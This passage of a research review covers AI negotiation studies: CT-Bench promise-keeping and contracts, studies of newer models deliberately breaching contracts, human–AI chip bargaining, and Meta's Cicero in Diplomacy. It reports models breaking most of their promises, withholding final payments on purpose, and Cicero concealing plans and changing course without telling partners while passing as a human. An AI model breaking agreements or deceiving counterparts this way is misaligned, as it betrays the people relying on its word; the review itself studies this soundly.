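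Nearly all of these results come from self-play, where a model that breaks promises plays a partner that does the same. A smaller set of games on the mutually dependent boards paired GPT-4.1 with other models. Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 kept 81 of its 109 promises to Haiku. GPT-4.1, the less reliable partner, averaged about 70 points, and Haiku averaged about 62.

Qwen-3-30B went much further. When it moved first against GPT-4.1, it kept 6 of its 102 promises and averaged 51.5 points to GPT-4.1's 3.2. Against a copy of itself it averaged only 5.8, while two copies of Haiku averaged 70 each. Breaking promises helped Qwen-3-30B when its partner handed over chips, but both players scored poorly when neither kept its promises. Qwen-3-30B also had to move first to exploit GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 moved first, Qwen-3-30B turned down trades that would have helped it and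 averaged 8 points to GPT-4.1's 0.

### Three kinds of contract

An enforced contract can remove this risk. Earlier researchers gave reinforcement learners fixed-form contracts with a single number to settle, but in CT-Bench the models negotiate the terms in conversation. They have eight turns to agree before anyone moves, and they play without a contract if they fail. Even with a contract, they can make other trades or promises during the game.

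In a code-enforced tile contract, the players agree on the squares for which each will give the other a chip. A separate judge model, Qwen-3-235B, converts the agreement into structured data that lists each square, the color of the chip, and which player gives and receives it. Both players must approve this version. Whenever a player moves onto a listed square, the program transfers the chip automatically. A player who owes a chip and has none left scores 0 for the whole game.

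The natural-language contract covers the same kind of agreement but remains as text rather than structured data. At each turn, the judge model processes the whole negotiation again and determines whether the agreement covers the proposed move.

Under a points contract, players agree to hand over up to 20 points when they reach the goal. The contract changes the players' incentives without requiring either to supply a chip for any particular move. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 on an asymmetric board, Blue needed a single red chip. Red asked for 20 points if Blue finished, and Blue offered 5. Red came down to 18 and rejected a counteroffer of 15, so Blue accepted 18. If Red then supplies the chip and both take six-move routes, Red gives up 5 points for the chip and gains 18 from the contract. Red ends with 83 points and Blue with 57, compared with 70 and 0 without cooperation.

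The next table gives the normalized joint reward with and without code-enforced tile contracts, in both modes. The second column shows how often each model broke its promises without a contract.

| Model | Promises broken | Promise mode, no contract | Promise mode, tile contract | Ordinary trading, no contract | Ordinary trading, tile contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
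| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the six models | – | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

In the promise mode, tile contracts raised the mean from 0.77 to 0.89, and the share of games in which both players finished from 60% to 79%. Almost all of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, while Haiku, Maverick and Scout barely changed. Haiku and Maverick had little room to improve, but Scout broke more than half its promises and still gained nothing from enforceable ones, so unreliability alone doesn't predict which models benefit.

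On asymmetric boards, the contracts mainly helped the weaker player. Blue's average score rose by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. Red had the stronger position and could have asked for more in return for its help, yet in 49% of these contracts the two players agreed to supply chips for the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that Red would have had to work out the terms and a new route at the same time, and that models fell back on an even split instead. This fits the difficulty with the promise mode, where Red also profits only by changing its route.

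Models bargained harder when negotiating over points. On asymmetric boards, only one player stood to receive anything in 39% of the points contracts, and in 74% of those with the Qwen models. Red, who always opened the negotiation, secured around 60% of the points even when the two players were equally placed. When the researchers hid each GPT-4.1 player's position and chips from the other, Red's average net gain from the agreement on asymmetric boards fell from 12.9 points to 5.1. The models could evidently recognize an advantage and demand points for it.

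They were much worse at acting on what they had agreed. Points contracts left the mean joint reward in the promise mode almost unchanged, at 0.78. GPT-4.1 signed one in every game, but none of its asymmetric boards ended with both players above their baselines. Red typically negotiated a good reward for helping Blue finish, then failed to collect it or spent too much collecting it. This is more likely inability than unwillingness, since helping was now in Red's own interest.

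### Why written promises backfired

On the mutually dependent boards, players did worse with natural-language contracts than with no contract. Both players finished in 46% of games with a natural-language contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a code-enforced tile contract.

The contracts' terms were not to blame, since both kinds of tile agreement covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per player. Each player needs two chips from the other on these boards, so a typical contract left a little more bargaining to do. Players proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game and accepted 1.4 under code-enforced contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under natural-language contracts. When models declined to trade, they cited the existing contract in their written reasoning 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under code-enforced ones. Wyse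 and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on an agreement that was not quite sufficient.

Another possibility is that the judge model misread the agreements. The researchers checked 1,155 moves it had approved and found three mistakes. That check would not catch moves it wrongly refused, which would do more harm to a player trying to reach the goal. But in the ordinary-trading version, players made almost exactly as many moves under natural-language contracts as under code-enforced ones, so frequent wrongful refusals seem unlikely.

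A gap may simply be easier to notice in a list of squares and colors than in a long conversation. In one negotiation on a mutually dependent board, a GPT-4.1 player offered a red chip for a blue square, and its partner claimed it could reach the goal alone, which is impossible on such a board. They corrected the squares over several messages before agreeing. Under a natural-language contract, the record of the agreement would have included all those mistakes.

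### How far the case for contracts goes

Wyse and colleagues conclude that contracts the models negotiate themselves can improve cooperation beyond what regular trading allows. The best support for this is that the mean was 0.89 with tile contracts in the promise mode, compared with 0.81 in ordinary trading without contracts. Within ordinary trading, tile contracts raised the mean only from 0.81 to 0.84, with a margin of error of about 0.02 on each figure, and natural-language contracts lowered it to 0.73. The share of asymmetric boards on which both players beat their baselines went from 20% without contracts to 17% with tile contracts and 26% with points contracts, but these differences are too small to be strong evidence.

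A small effect is to be expected here, because an ordinary trade is complete as soon as both sides agree, leaving no later promise for a contract to protect. The Qwen results fit this explanation, since both models did far better under ordinary trading than in the promise mode, even without a contract. CT-Bench therefore supports a narrower claim than the conclusion. Enforcement helps when one side must hand over chips first and the other may not do so later, and it helps most when the players are unreliable.

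A contract can also lower the scores of players who trust each other with good reason. On mutually dependent boards, two copies of Haiku each scored a perfect 70 without a contract and 65 with a tile contract. When Haiku played GPT-4.1, tile contracts removed GPT-4.1's advantage and left each player with about 60 points, but their joint reward fell from about 132 to 120. But when GPT-4.1 played Qwen-3-30B, the same contracts raised GPT-4.1's average from nearly zero to around 50.

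Using joint reward as the main measure favors generous models. Under ordinary trading without contracts, the two Llama models had the highest joint rewards and made about twice as many trades as the other models. The researchers also counted "bad trades," which didn't benefit a player who could already finish alone, and the Llama models proposed or accepted substantially more of them. A person whose chips Maverick was trading might not want it to play this way. The prompt explicitly discouraged generosity, so a likely source is training to be helpful, along with miscalculation.

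Most results also come from only one game per board for each model. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 five times per board, the ranking of contract types stayed the same, but with natural-language contracts, the share of games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points.

The contract games here are harder than most. Contracts have a far larger effect in simple matrix games, where they only have to change a few payoffs. For such games, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports a mean *CoopEval* score of 0.072 without any mechanism and 0.801 with contracts.

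### Do newer models keep their word?

The six models in CT-Bench were well behind the strongest available by late 2026. Newer models have not solved the problem, at least for unenforced agreements. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash as customers and suppliers under contracts written in ordinary language. In the main setting, a caterer supplies dishes over 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries alternating, and no court or program enforces the terms. The prompt told each model to maximize its own payoff.

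To measure reliability, the researchers gave the models 180 prepared contracts and paired them with a program that kept to the terms until the other side broke them. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. Among the models playing the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often. It typically withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived, much as a CT-Bench player might stop handing over chips after securing its own route to the goal. It averaged 366 points, compared with 344 for a program that kept to the contract.

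Most of these breaches were deliberate. The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, and a preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% for suppliers, who faced spoilage and changing prices. Prompts that forbade the models from being the first to break the contract, or that described a continuing relationship, reduced breaches to between 3% and 13% of games. So the models could usually keep an agreement, but whether they did depended heavily on what they took their task to be. The same applies to CT-Bench's range of 1% to 94%, since all six models there had instructions to be selfish.

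The newer models may be better at finding good terms. When nothing in the environment was random, as in CT-Bench, they negotiated fairly efficient contracts, some of them on the Pareto frontier. They did much worse when prices and deliveries were highly unpredictable. In one such setting, only three of nine model pairings reached agreements that benefited both sides on average.

A simpler experiment found a much narrower range of promise-breaking than CT-Bench did. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in one-shot games that followed a round of public announcements. The models departed from their announced move in 56.6% of cases on average, mostly without any sign in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make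 these promises. Many of the departures also hurt nobody. Models took 73% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group and 38% of the opportunities to gain by harming it. Keeping a promised chip in CT-Bench is closer to the second kind.

### People, models and Bayesian agents in a chip market

CT-Bench had no human players, so its scores have no human comparison. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) provides one for a simpler kind of chip trading, with no board and chips that are worth money.

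The game has two, three or four colors of chips, and each of the three players starts with 10 chips of every color. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other color, each player has a private value drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns making three offers each, and every offer proposes trading some number of chips of one color for some number of another. The other two players privately accept or decline, and if both accept, the computer randomly picks one of them to make the trade. Players can't talk to each other, and accepted trades go through at once, so no one can break a promise. At the end, each player earns the increase in the value of their chips.

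Suppose one player values blue chips at $0.20 each, another values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. If the first sells the second five blue chips for five green ones, the seller gains 5 × $0.30 = $1.50 and the buyer gains 5 × $0.40 = $2.00. But neither knows the other's value for blue chips, so a seller who asks for more green chips may earn more or lose the sale.

The researchers recruited 216 people online to play 144 games in groups of three. They then repeated the games, with the same starting chips and values, using groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 2024 models), and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program written for this game that tracks which values the other players might have and rules some out whenever someone accepts or declines an offer. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself and accepts any offer that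 leaves it better off.

The first three columns of figures show each group's total gain as a share of the largest gain possible without leaving anyone worse off. The last two describe accepted offers in the three-color game.

| Players | Two colors | Three colors | Four colors | Average gain to proposer | Chips offered per chip requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
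| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o groups did about as well as people, with no statistically significant differences between them. The Bayesian agents scored highest, with a clear lead over people in the three- and four-color games. A score of 100% is unrealistic because it represents what a planner who knew everyone's values could achieve, and no bargaining procedure can guarantee that result when values are private.

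Players with similar totals traded in very different ways. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. GPT-4o tended to offer far more than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. Bayesian agents drove hard bargains, which others often rejected, but their completed trades were large and valuable.

GPT-4o's generosity did its groups little harm because every player was GPT-4o. Whatever a proposer gave away went to another copy, so the group's total stayed the same. In a mixed group, the money could go to a player other than GPT-4o. Qian and colleagues warn that more demanding opponents could exploit such a generous player, but they ran no mixed games to test this.

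It is also doubtful that GPT-4o was being generous on purpose. Both language models sometimes proposed trades that lost them money, even though they were instructed not to. Human players' screens showed what their chips would be worth if an offer went through, while the models had to calculate the gain themselves, following an explanation in their prompt for making offers. The conditions were therefore less equal than intended, and some of what looks like a conciliatory style may be poor calculation.

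The researchers interpret people's one-for-one offers as a sign of fairness norms. But trading equal numbers of chips doesn't give players equal gains when they value the chips differently, and a one-for-one trade is also the easiest offer to think of. People reported no more mental effort in the four-color game than in the two-color game, which suggests that they were using a simple rule. When two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, made one-for-one offers about 90% of the time, the researchers attributed it to "lazy generation." People's one-for-one offers could come from either fairness or low effort, and participants' own accounts give some support to both readings, with 112 responses mentioning profit, 56 mentioning collaboration and 55 describing a strategy based on colors.

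GPT-4o's readiness to accept trades also meant that its players often had too few chips left to take a better offer later. In the researchers' example, a player accepted a trade of nine red chips for nine blue ones, a gain of $1.80. On the next turn someone offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, worth $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left.

The Bayesian agents' success also depended on their partners. They assume that a partner will accept any gain, however small, and in these games every partner was a Bayesian agent that did. People often refuse small gains, and in the Colored Trails experiments responders rejected the equilibrium proposer's lopsided offers. The Bayesian agents' result shows how much value agents can gain through careful inference in this market, but it doesn't show that they would beat people in games that include people.

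In a follow-up, *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) put people and a language model in the same games. They first wrote more elaborate prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the small models that had done poorly in the earlier study. Groups of these agents reached 59.5% of the best possible gain, compared with 53.7% for the people in that earlier study. Some of the language models' weakness in the first experiment therefore came from their prompts.

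The researchers then let 243 people, in groups of three, use the model in one of three ways. It could suggest a move, comment on a move the player had drafted, or take the turn itself. When players could hand over their turns, group gains were 8.4 percentage points higher than in the earlier human-only groups. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10), and the human-only groups had played in a separate study. With the other two kinds of help, gains were hardly different from those of the human-only groups.

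The model proposed larger trades than people did, averaging 12 or 13 chips compared with about 10. In the games where it made suggestions, accepted trades that started with the model created $3.20 of joint gain, compared with $2.68 for trades that people devised alone. People who asked for a suggestion changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. When asked how they would play again, 44% of participants said they would choose the suggestions, and only 19% would let the model play for them.

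## How Cicero plays Diplomacy

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays Diplomacy with people and negotiates with them in English. As in CT-Bench's promise mode, players need help from others who may break their word. Cicero uses a language model to write messages and a separate planner to choose moves, whereas a CT-Bench player uses a single language model for both. This separation makes it easier to trace where Cicero's cooperation comes from.

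### The rules, and why players need each other

In Diplomacy, seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them contain supply centers. Each player starts with three or four centers and the same number of units, which are armies or fleets. Capturing more centers lets a player build more units, and a player who controls 18 centers wins outright.

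Most games end without an outright winner, and the players then share the points. Cicero's games used this rule:

score of a player = (that player's centers)² / (sum of all players' squared centers)

If the final counts are 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0, the leader scores 100/238, or 42%, and the runner-up scores 64/238, or 27%. Scores always add up to 100%, so the average is one seventh, or 14.3%. Joint reward, the main measure in CT-Bench, would be uninformative here because it never changes. Two players can both raise their scores by working together, but only by lowering someone else's.

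Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. They can promise anything, but no promise is binding. Everyone then submits orders for all their units at the same time, so nobody can wait to see whether a partner keeps their word. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water.

Support is the main reason to cooperate. Suppose France has an army in Belgium, Germany has one in Holland, and England has a fleet in the North Sea. All units are equally strong. If the French army attacks Holland alone, it is one against one and neither unit moves. If the English fleet supports the attack, it is two against one, so the German army has to leave and France can take the supply center in Holland.

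England gains no territory from this, and its fleet can do nothing else that turn. England may help because France has promised support later, or because a weaker Germany suits it. The two players have to agree on the details, since a support order works only if it matches the move exactly. If England supports the army in Belgium to hold its position but that army attacks Holland, the support is wasted. Germany can ask a neighbor to support its army in Holland, which would make it two against two and stop the attack.

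Researchers have often used no-press Diplomacy, a version without messages in which players can communicate only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbor's unit.

### Self-play taught the wrong conventions

In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further in self-play. The network beat the rule-based programs of the time both before and after self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the self-play version did better among other self-play agents but worse among agents that imitated people.

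A program called DORA went further and used no human data. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) first tested it in a two-player version, France against Austria. In 26 games against top human players, DORA won 87% of the points, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and put one copy of an agent in games with six copies of another. SearchBot, in the table, is an earlier program that plans with models trained on human games.

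| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human data | DORA | 3.2% |

The games between two DORA runs are the most informative. Both runs used the same method and should be about equally strong, yet a lone agent from either run scored far below the 14.3% average when playing with six from the other. This is more likely to be because each run had settled on its own conventions, as in the lever game, than because the agents played weakly. When two allies attack a third player, for example, either one can attack while the other supports. Both arrangements work, but an agent that has learned one is a useless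 ally to agents that have learned the other.

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues held a 200-game no-press tournament in which each game had one program and six people. DORA's average score was 13%, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. That is close to the average for all players, but poor for a method that had beaten top players one on one. Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which program was which. One noted that DORA repeatedly played as if a hostile neighbor would not attack, and did not allow for human vindictiveness. Another complained that it attacked too many players at once and turned them all against it.

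The tournament also included two versions of a program, Diplodocus, which trained in self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. They averaged 27% and 26%, more than any other player with more than two games. The standard errors were about 4 percentage points, so these results do not show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is hard to attribute to chance. Cicero uses the same idea and also talks with other players.

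### A language model that writes from a plan

Meta obtained records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy.net. Players had exchanged nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 of them. Bakhtin and colleagues started with a language model that had already been trained on internet text and had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They trained it further to predict each message from the conversation so far, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating. During play, Cicero always set that rating to the highest value so that the model would imitate stronger players.

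A model trained this way sounds like a Diplomacy player, but it may offer support that Cicero doesn't plan to give or suggest an impossible move. The researchers therefore added another input, the *intent*, which is a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. In one example where Cicero plays England, the model's message asks France for support when the intent has England moving into Belgium with French support, and offers support when the intent has England supporting a French move into Belgium.

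To learn this connection, the model needed an intent for every message in its training data. The researchers trained a second model to predict orders from conversations and used it to label the messages. The orders that players later submitted would have been unreliable labels, because a player may have lied in a message or changed plans after a later one.

They wanted this labeling model to learn from honest play. For each turn in its training data, they estimated how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn." They removed the 5% of turns most likely to draw such a complaint and treated the rest as truthful. To handle changes of plan, they cut off each conversation at the message they wanted to label and added lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered the orders. The labeling model then predicted orders as if the negotiation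 had just ended in agreement.

The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) report a test on 194 messages the researchers labeled by hand. The predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a basic version of the model. Removing the suspicious turns accounted for 4 points of this 20-percentage-point improvement.

The model that wrote Cicero's messages trained on human messages, including lies. The label on each lie described the orders the message proposed rather than the orders the liar submitted, so the model learned to write messages that match the intent it receives.

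During play, the planner supplies the intent. Cicero's half is always the orders it currently plans to submit. For the recipient's half, Cicero considers only orders that a person might plausibly propose and that the recipient is at least a tenth as likely to play as their most likely choice. From these, Cicero picks the orders that are best for itself. Its requests therefore serve its own interest, but the other player might accept them.

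### Predicting what people will do

The planner has to predict the orders of six other players. Players can easily manipulate the predictions of a model that simply imitates human games. In one test position, such a model gave a 94% probability that England would move an army to Norway. When Russia thanked England for agreeing to move the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, the model gave an 85% probability that England would move there. In human games, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement, and the model treated this sign of agreement as a cause of the move.

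Cicero corrects for this with a method called piKL, from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. A player's strategy π gives a probability to each action, and the player chooses π to maximize

expected value of π − λ × D(π, τ)

Here τ is the human-imitation policy, the probabilities that a model trained on human games gives to each action. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ. It is the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over actions a drawn from π, and it is zero when π and τ are identical. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from τ.

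At the best strategy, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. This requires Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) to be the same for every action, where Q(a) is the action's expected value given what the others are likely to do. Rearranging gives the planning rule:

π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose a player has two actions. People choose the usual one 90% of the time, and it is worth 0. They choose the other 10% of the time, and it is worth 1. The usual action has a weight of 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9 for any value of λ.

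| λ | Weight of the better action | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 × exp(0.1) = 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.1 × exp(1) = 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 × exp(5) = 14.8 | 0.94 |

At λ = 10, the prediction is almost pure imitation. At λ = 0.2, the player almost always takes the better action, however unusual it is. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.46.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method in no-press Diplomacy. At λ = 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as high in games against six imitation agents. DORA predicted only 29.1% of people's orders correctly.

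In a real game, the value of an action depends on the other players' choices, which depend in turn on everyone else's. The planner therefore starts with a guess, applies the rule to each player, averages the result with its earlier predictions, and repeats. Cicero also doesn't know how closely a given opponent follows human habits, so at each step it draws λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. Values in Cicero are shares of the final score, from 0 to 1. An action worth one extra percentage point has its odds multiplied by about 22,000 at the smallest λ and by 1.03 at the largest. (Cicero also adjusts λ to the uncertainty of the position.)

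Conversations are private, so Cicero makes a separate prediction for each opponent, using only the messages the two have exchanged. If Cicero and Italy agree to attack Austria, Cicero should predict Austria's moves without assuming that Austria knows about the agreement. Cicero then combines the predictions and allows for plans other players may have made with each other.

Finally, Cicero chooses its own orders by picking the action with the highest value of Q(a) + λ log τ(a), where λ is only 0.003. The probability τ(a) takes account of the conversation, so it is usually higher for an action that fits what Cicero has said. If the promised action is ten times as likely under τ as an alternative, it gets an advantage of 0.003 × log(10), or about 0.7 percentage points of final score. This is enough to break ties in favor of keeping the promise, but not to outweigh a larger gain from breaking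 it.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the planner with a position in which Cicero, as France, is fighting England and proposes a truce. In one version, England agrees and asks Cicero to withdraw its fleet. Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will also withdraw, pulls the fleet back and starts moving its armies away from the coast. In another version, England answers that it can't trust Cicero. Cicero then puts the chance of an English attack at about 90% and keeps fighting. In a third, England agrees only if Cicero's armies leave Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving would make it too vulnerable. Cicero doubts a promise when breaking it would benefit the other player, and it has no separate lie detector.

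### Estimating what a position is worth

The planner looks only one turn ahead, then judges the resulting position with a value model, a network that estimates each player's final score. Human games alone provide too little data to train this network, because each of the roughly 100,000 recorded results is a very noisy guide to the value of any one position in that game. The researchers therefore trained it in self-play, using a version of piKL to keep the players close to human behavior.

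These training games contained no messages, because generating conversations for all of them would have taken a great deal of computation. Instead, the researchers started from a model of which orders the seven players tend to give together in human games. If English support and French attacks often occur together in the records, the model reproduces that combination without the conversation that arranged it. The value model can therefore reflect the benefits of alliances without any negotiation as input.

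Self-play made Cicero stronger. In simulated games against six agents that imitate people, Cicero scored 32.0% with a value model trained through self-play and 25.8% with one trained only on human games.

### Choosing when to speak and what to hold back

The language model made mistakes even with a plan to follow, so Cicero checks each draft before sending it. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. The researchers trained them to tell real messages from corrupted ones, such as a message with the wrong country or number. Together they caught 83% of nonsense messages in a small test and blocked about half of all drafts in the league games.

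Another filter removes draft messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, a sign that the message contradicts the plan. Experts checked 1,013 messages and found only 20 that contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of these (65%), but it also removed 24% of the other messages. The researchers had used the same messages to set the filter's threshold, so it could be less accurate on new ones.

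A third filter helps Cicero conceal a plan without having to lie about it. A message that matches the plan may reveal an attack to its target, so Cicero estimates how each draft would change the recipient's orders and how that would affect its own expected score. When eight drafts differ enough in value, it discards the worst three. Experts who compared kept and discarded messages preferred the kept ones 62% of the time.

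The researchers also designed Cicero to send messages often. A model trained on human timing would have sent too few, because the top 5% of players send almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. In the first two game years, Cicero tries to contact every player at the start of each turn. After that, it tries to contact a player whenever its plan for the two of them includes support, a convoy or a joint attack.

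### What the plan added to the messages

Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the language model in 126 game situations to measure the effect of intents.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
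| Conversation, board and intent (Cicero) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement in factual accuracy came from access to the board, and intents added only four more correct messages out of 126. Intents improved consistency with the plan more, adding 12 consistent messages. The raters were on the research team and had chosen the situations for being interesting, but they did not know which version had written each message.

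Better messages did not lead to better scores in simulation. Against six imitation agents, Cicero scored 32.0% in its standard form, 35.5% without intents or filters, and 35.8% with only the nonsense filters removed. The number of messages mattered far more. Cicero scored 13.7% when it sent none and 50.4% when it sent about four times as many as usual. According to the researchers, imitation agents have learned to associate many friendly messages with a friendly player, regardless of what the messages say. Against six copies of Cicero, sending more messages made almost no difference. These results are little evidence of how people would respond to nonsense, so the main support for using intents comes from the expert ratings.

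In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) also found that talk mattered little among copies of Cicero. They ran 180 games in which three of the seven copies could send messages. In each game, these three sent either ordinary messages, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old games. Copies in the best condition gained only 0.2 more supply centers than those sending random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. Talk may still help, since in Meta's simulations a Cicero that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5% against six ordinary copies, below the 14.3% average.

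### Forty games against people

Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league on webDiplomacy.net. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues emphasize that Cicero's score is more than double, but the opponents' average follows from Cicero's because the other six players share the remaining points. It is equally fair to compare Cicero's score with the 14.3% that an average player would get.

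Cicero ranked fourth of the 46 participants who had played more than one game, which put it in the top 10%. One of the people ahead of it averaged 35% over 11 games, so Cicero was a strong player but not clearly better than the best people in the league. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

Cicero's opponents did not know they were facing an AI in a given game. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but the researchers revealed Cicero's identity only after the experiment. They wanted to see whether it could pass as a person, and they expected players who knew to treat it differently. In earlier no-press games, several people had said they tried to identify the program so they could attack it. No message during the 40 games showed that anyone suspected an AI, although one player mentioned suspecting one in a chat after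 a game.

The league therefore shows how people cooperate with Cicero when they think it is a person. Secrecy does not seem to explain all of its success. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which people knew that a program was playing. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 games, compared with the roughly 14 it would have won if all players were equally strong.

The short negotiations probably helped Cicero too, because it sometimes contradicted itself. In one test game, playing Austria, it suggested that Italy move to Venice and later objected to that move. The researchers suspect that players overlooked such mistakes because they were short of time and people make similar ones. The researchers also expect longer negotiations to be harder for a program.

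### Where the cooperation came from

Cicero's planner could not work out the value of a good reputation. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only through the players' actions in the current turn, and did not model how its words might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its intents included orders for later turns, but these came from a model that imitated people, not from planning. Intents also gave Cicero little control over asking questions, explaining its actions or revealing information strategically.

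Cicero could therefore make only part of the calculation that supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its value model took the board and recent orders as input, so its estimates might reflect that an attack on an ally had led to a war. But the input did not include messages, so the model could not distinguish a broken promise from an attack on a player who had never received one.

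Counting successful supports helps to separate the sources of Cicero's cooperation. The *Supplementary Materials* report how often, per game, Cicero and another player coordinated a supported move, with one ordering the support and the other making the matching move. For the same positions, the researchers also calculated what Cicero would have ordered before the turn's conversations and what Diplodocus, which ignores messages, would have ordered.

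| Source of the orders | Coordinated supported moves per game |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus | 1.6 |
| Cicero before the turn's conversations | 2.1 |
| Cicero after the turn's conversations | 2.6 |
| Human players in the same games | 3.5 |

More than half of Cicero's coordination could therefore have come from a program that reads no messages but has learned how people move. Talking during the turn raised Cicero's earlier figure by about a quarter, but people still coordinated more than Cicero did. The comparison is rough, because the other players had chosen their orders after talking to the real Cicero, and Diplodocus differs from Cicero in other ways.

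Cicero learned its language from human data, along with conventions such as which alliances are normal, which moves signal friendship, and how players respond to an offer. DORA shows how much these matter, since it could play superbly against one opponent and still be a poor ally. Cicero used planning to choose partners and deals, always to improve its own score. An agent that only imitated people scored 4.5% against six Ciceros, so planning made Cicero stronger. Planning also made its cooperation conditional, as when it accepted part of England's truce and refused the rest.

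Cicero's honesty came largely from design, although researchers have since disputed how honest it was in practice. Its designers chose to base its messages on its real plans, filter out contradictions and have it contact possible partners. Nobody told Cicero which players to help, so it worked out its individual alliances itself. But its habits of cooperation came from human players and its main safeguards against lying from its designers, so it is at most a weak example of emergent cooperation. DORA is a purer case of agents learning to coordinate for themselves, but it worked only among agents that had trained together.

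## How honest and cooperative Cicero was

Meta presented Cicero as evidence that a program could play Diplomacy well without much lying. Players often lie in the game, but Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Critics who read transcripts of its games called it an expert liar. The two sides disagree about both what Cicero did and what counts as a lie.

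### What the design guarantees

Cicero bases each message on the orders it plans to submit that turn. It recalculates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and submits the latest version at the end of the turn. A promise can therefore match the plan when Cicero sends it and conflict with the plan one message later. The design does not require Cicero to tell the other player about the change. The planner slightly prefers orders that fit the conversation, but this does not prevent such changes.

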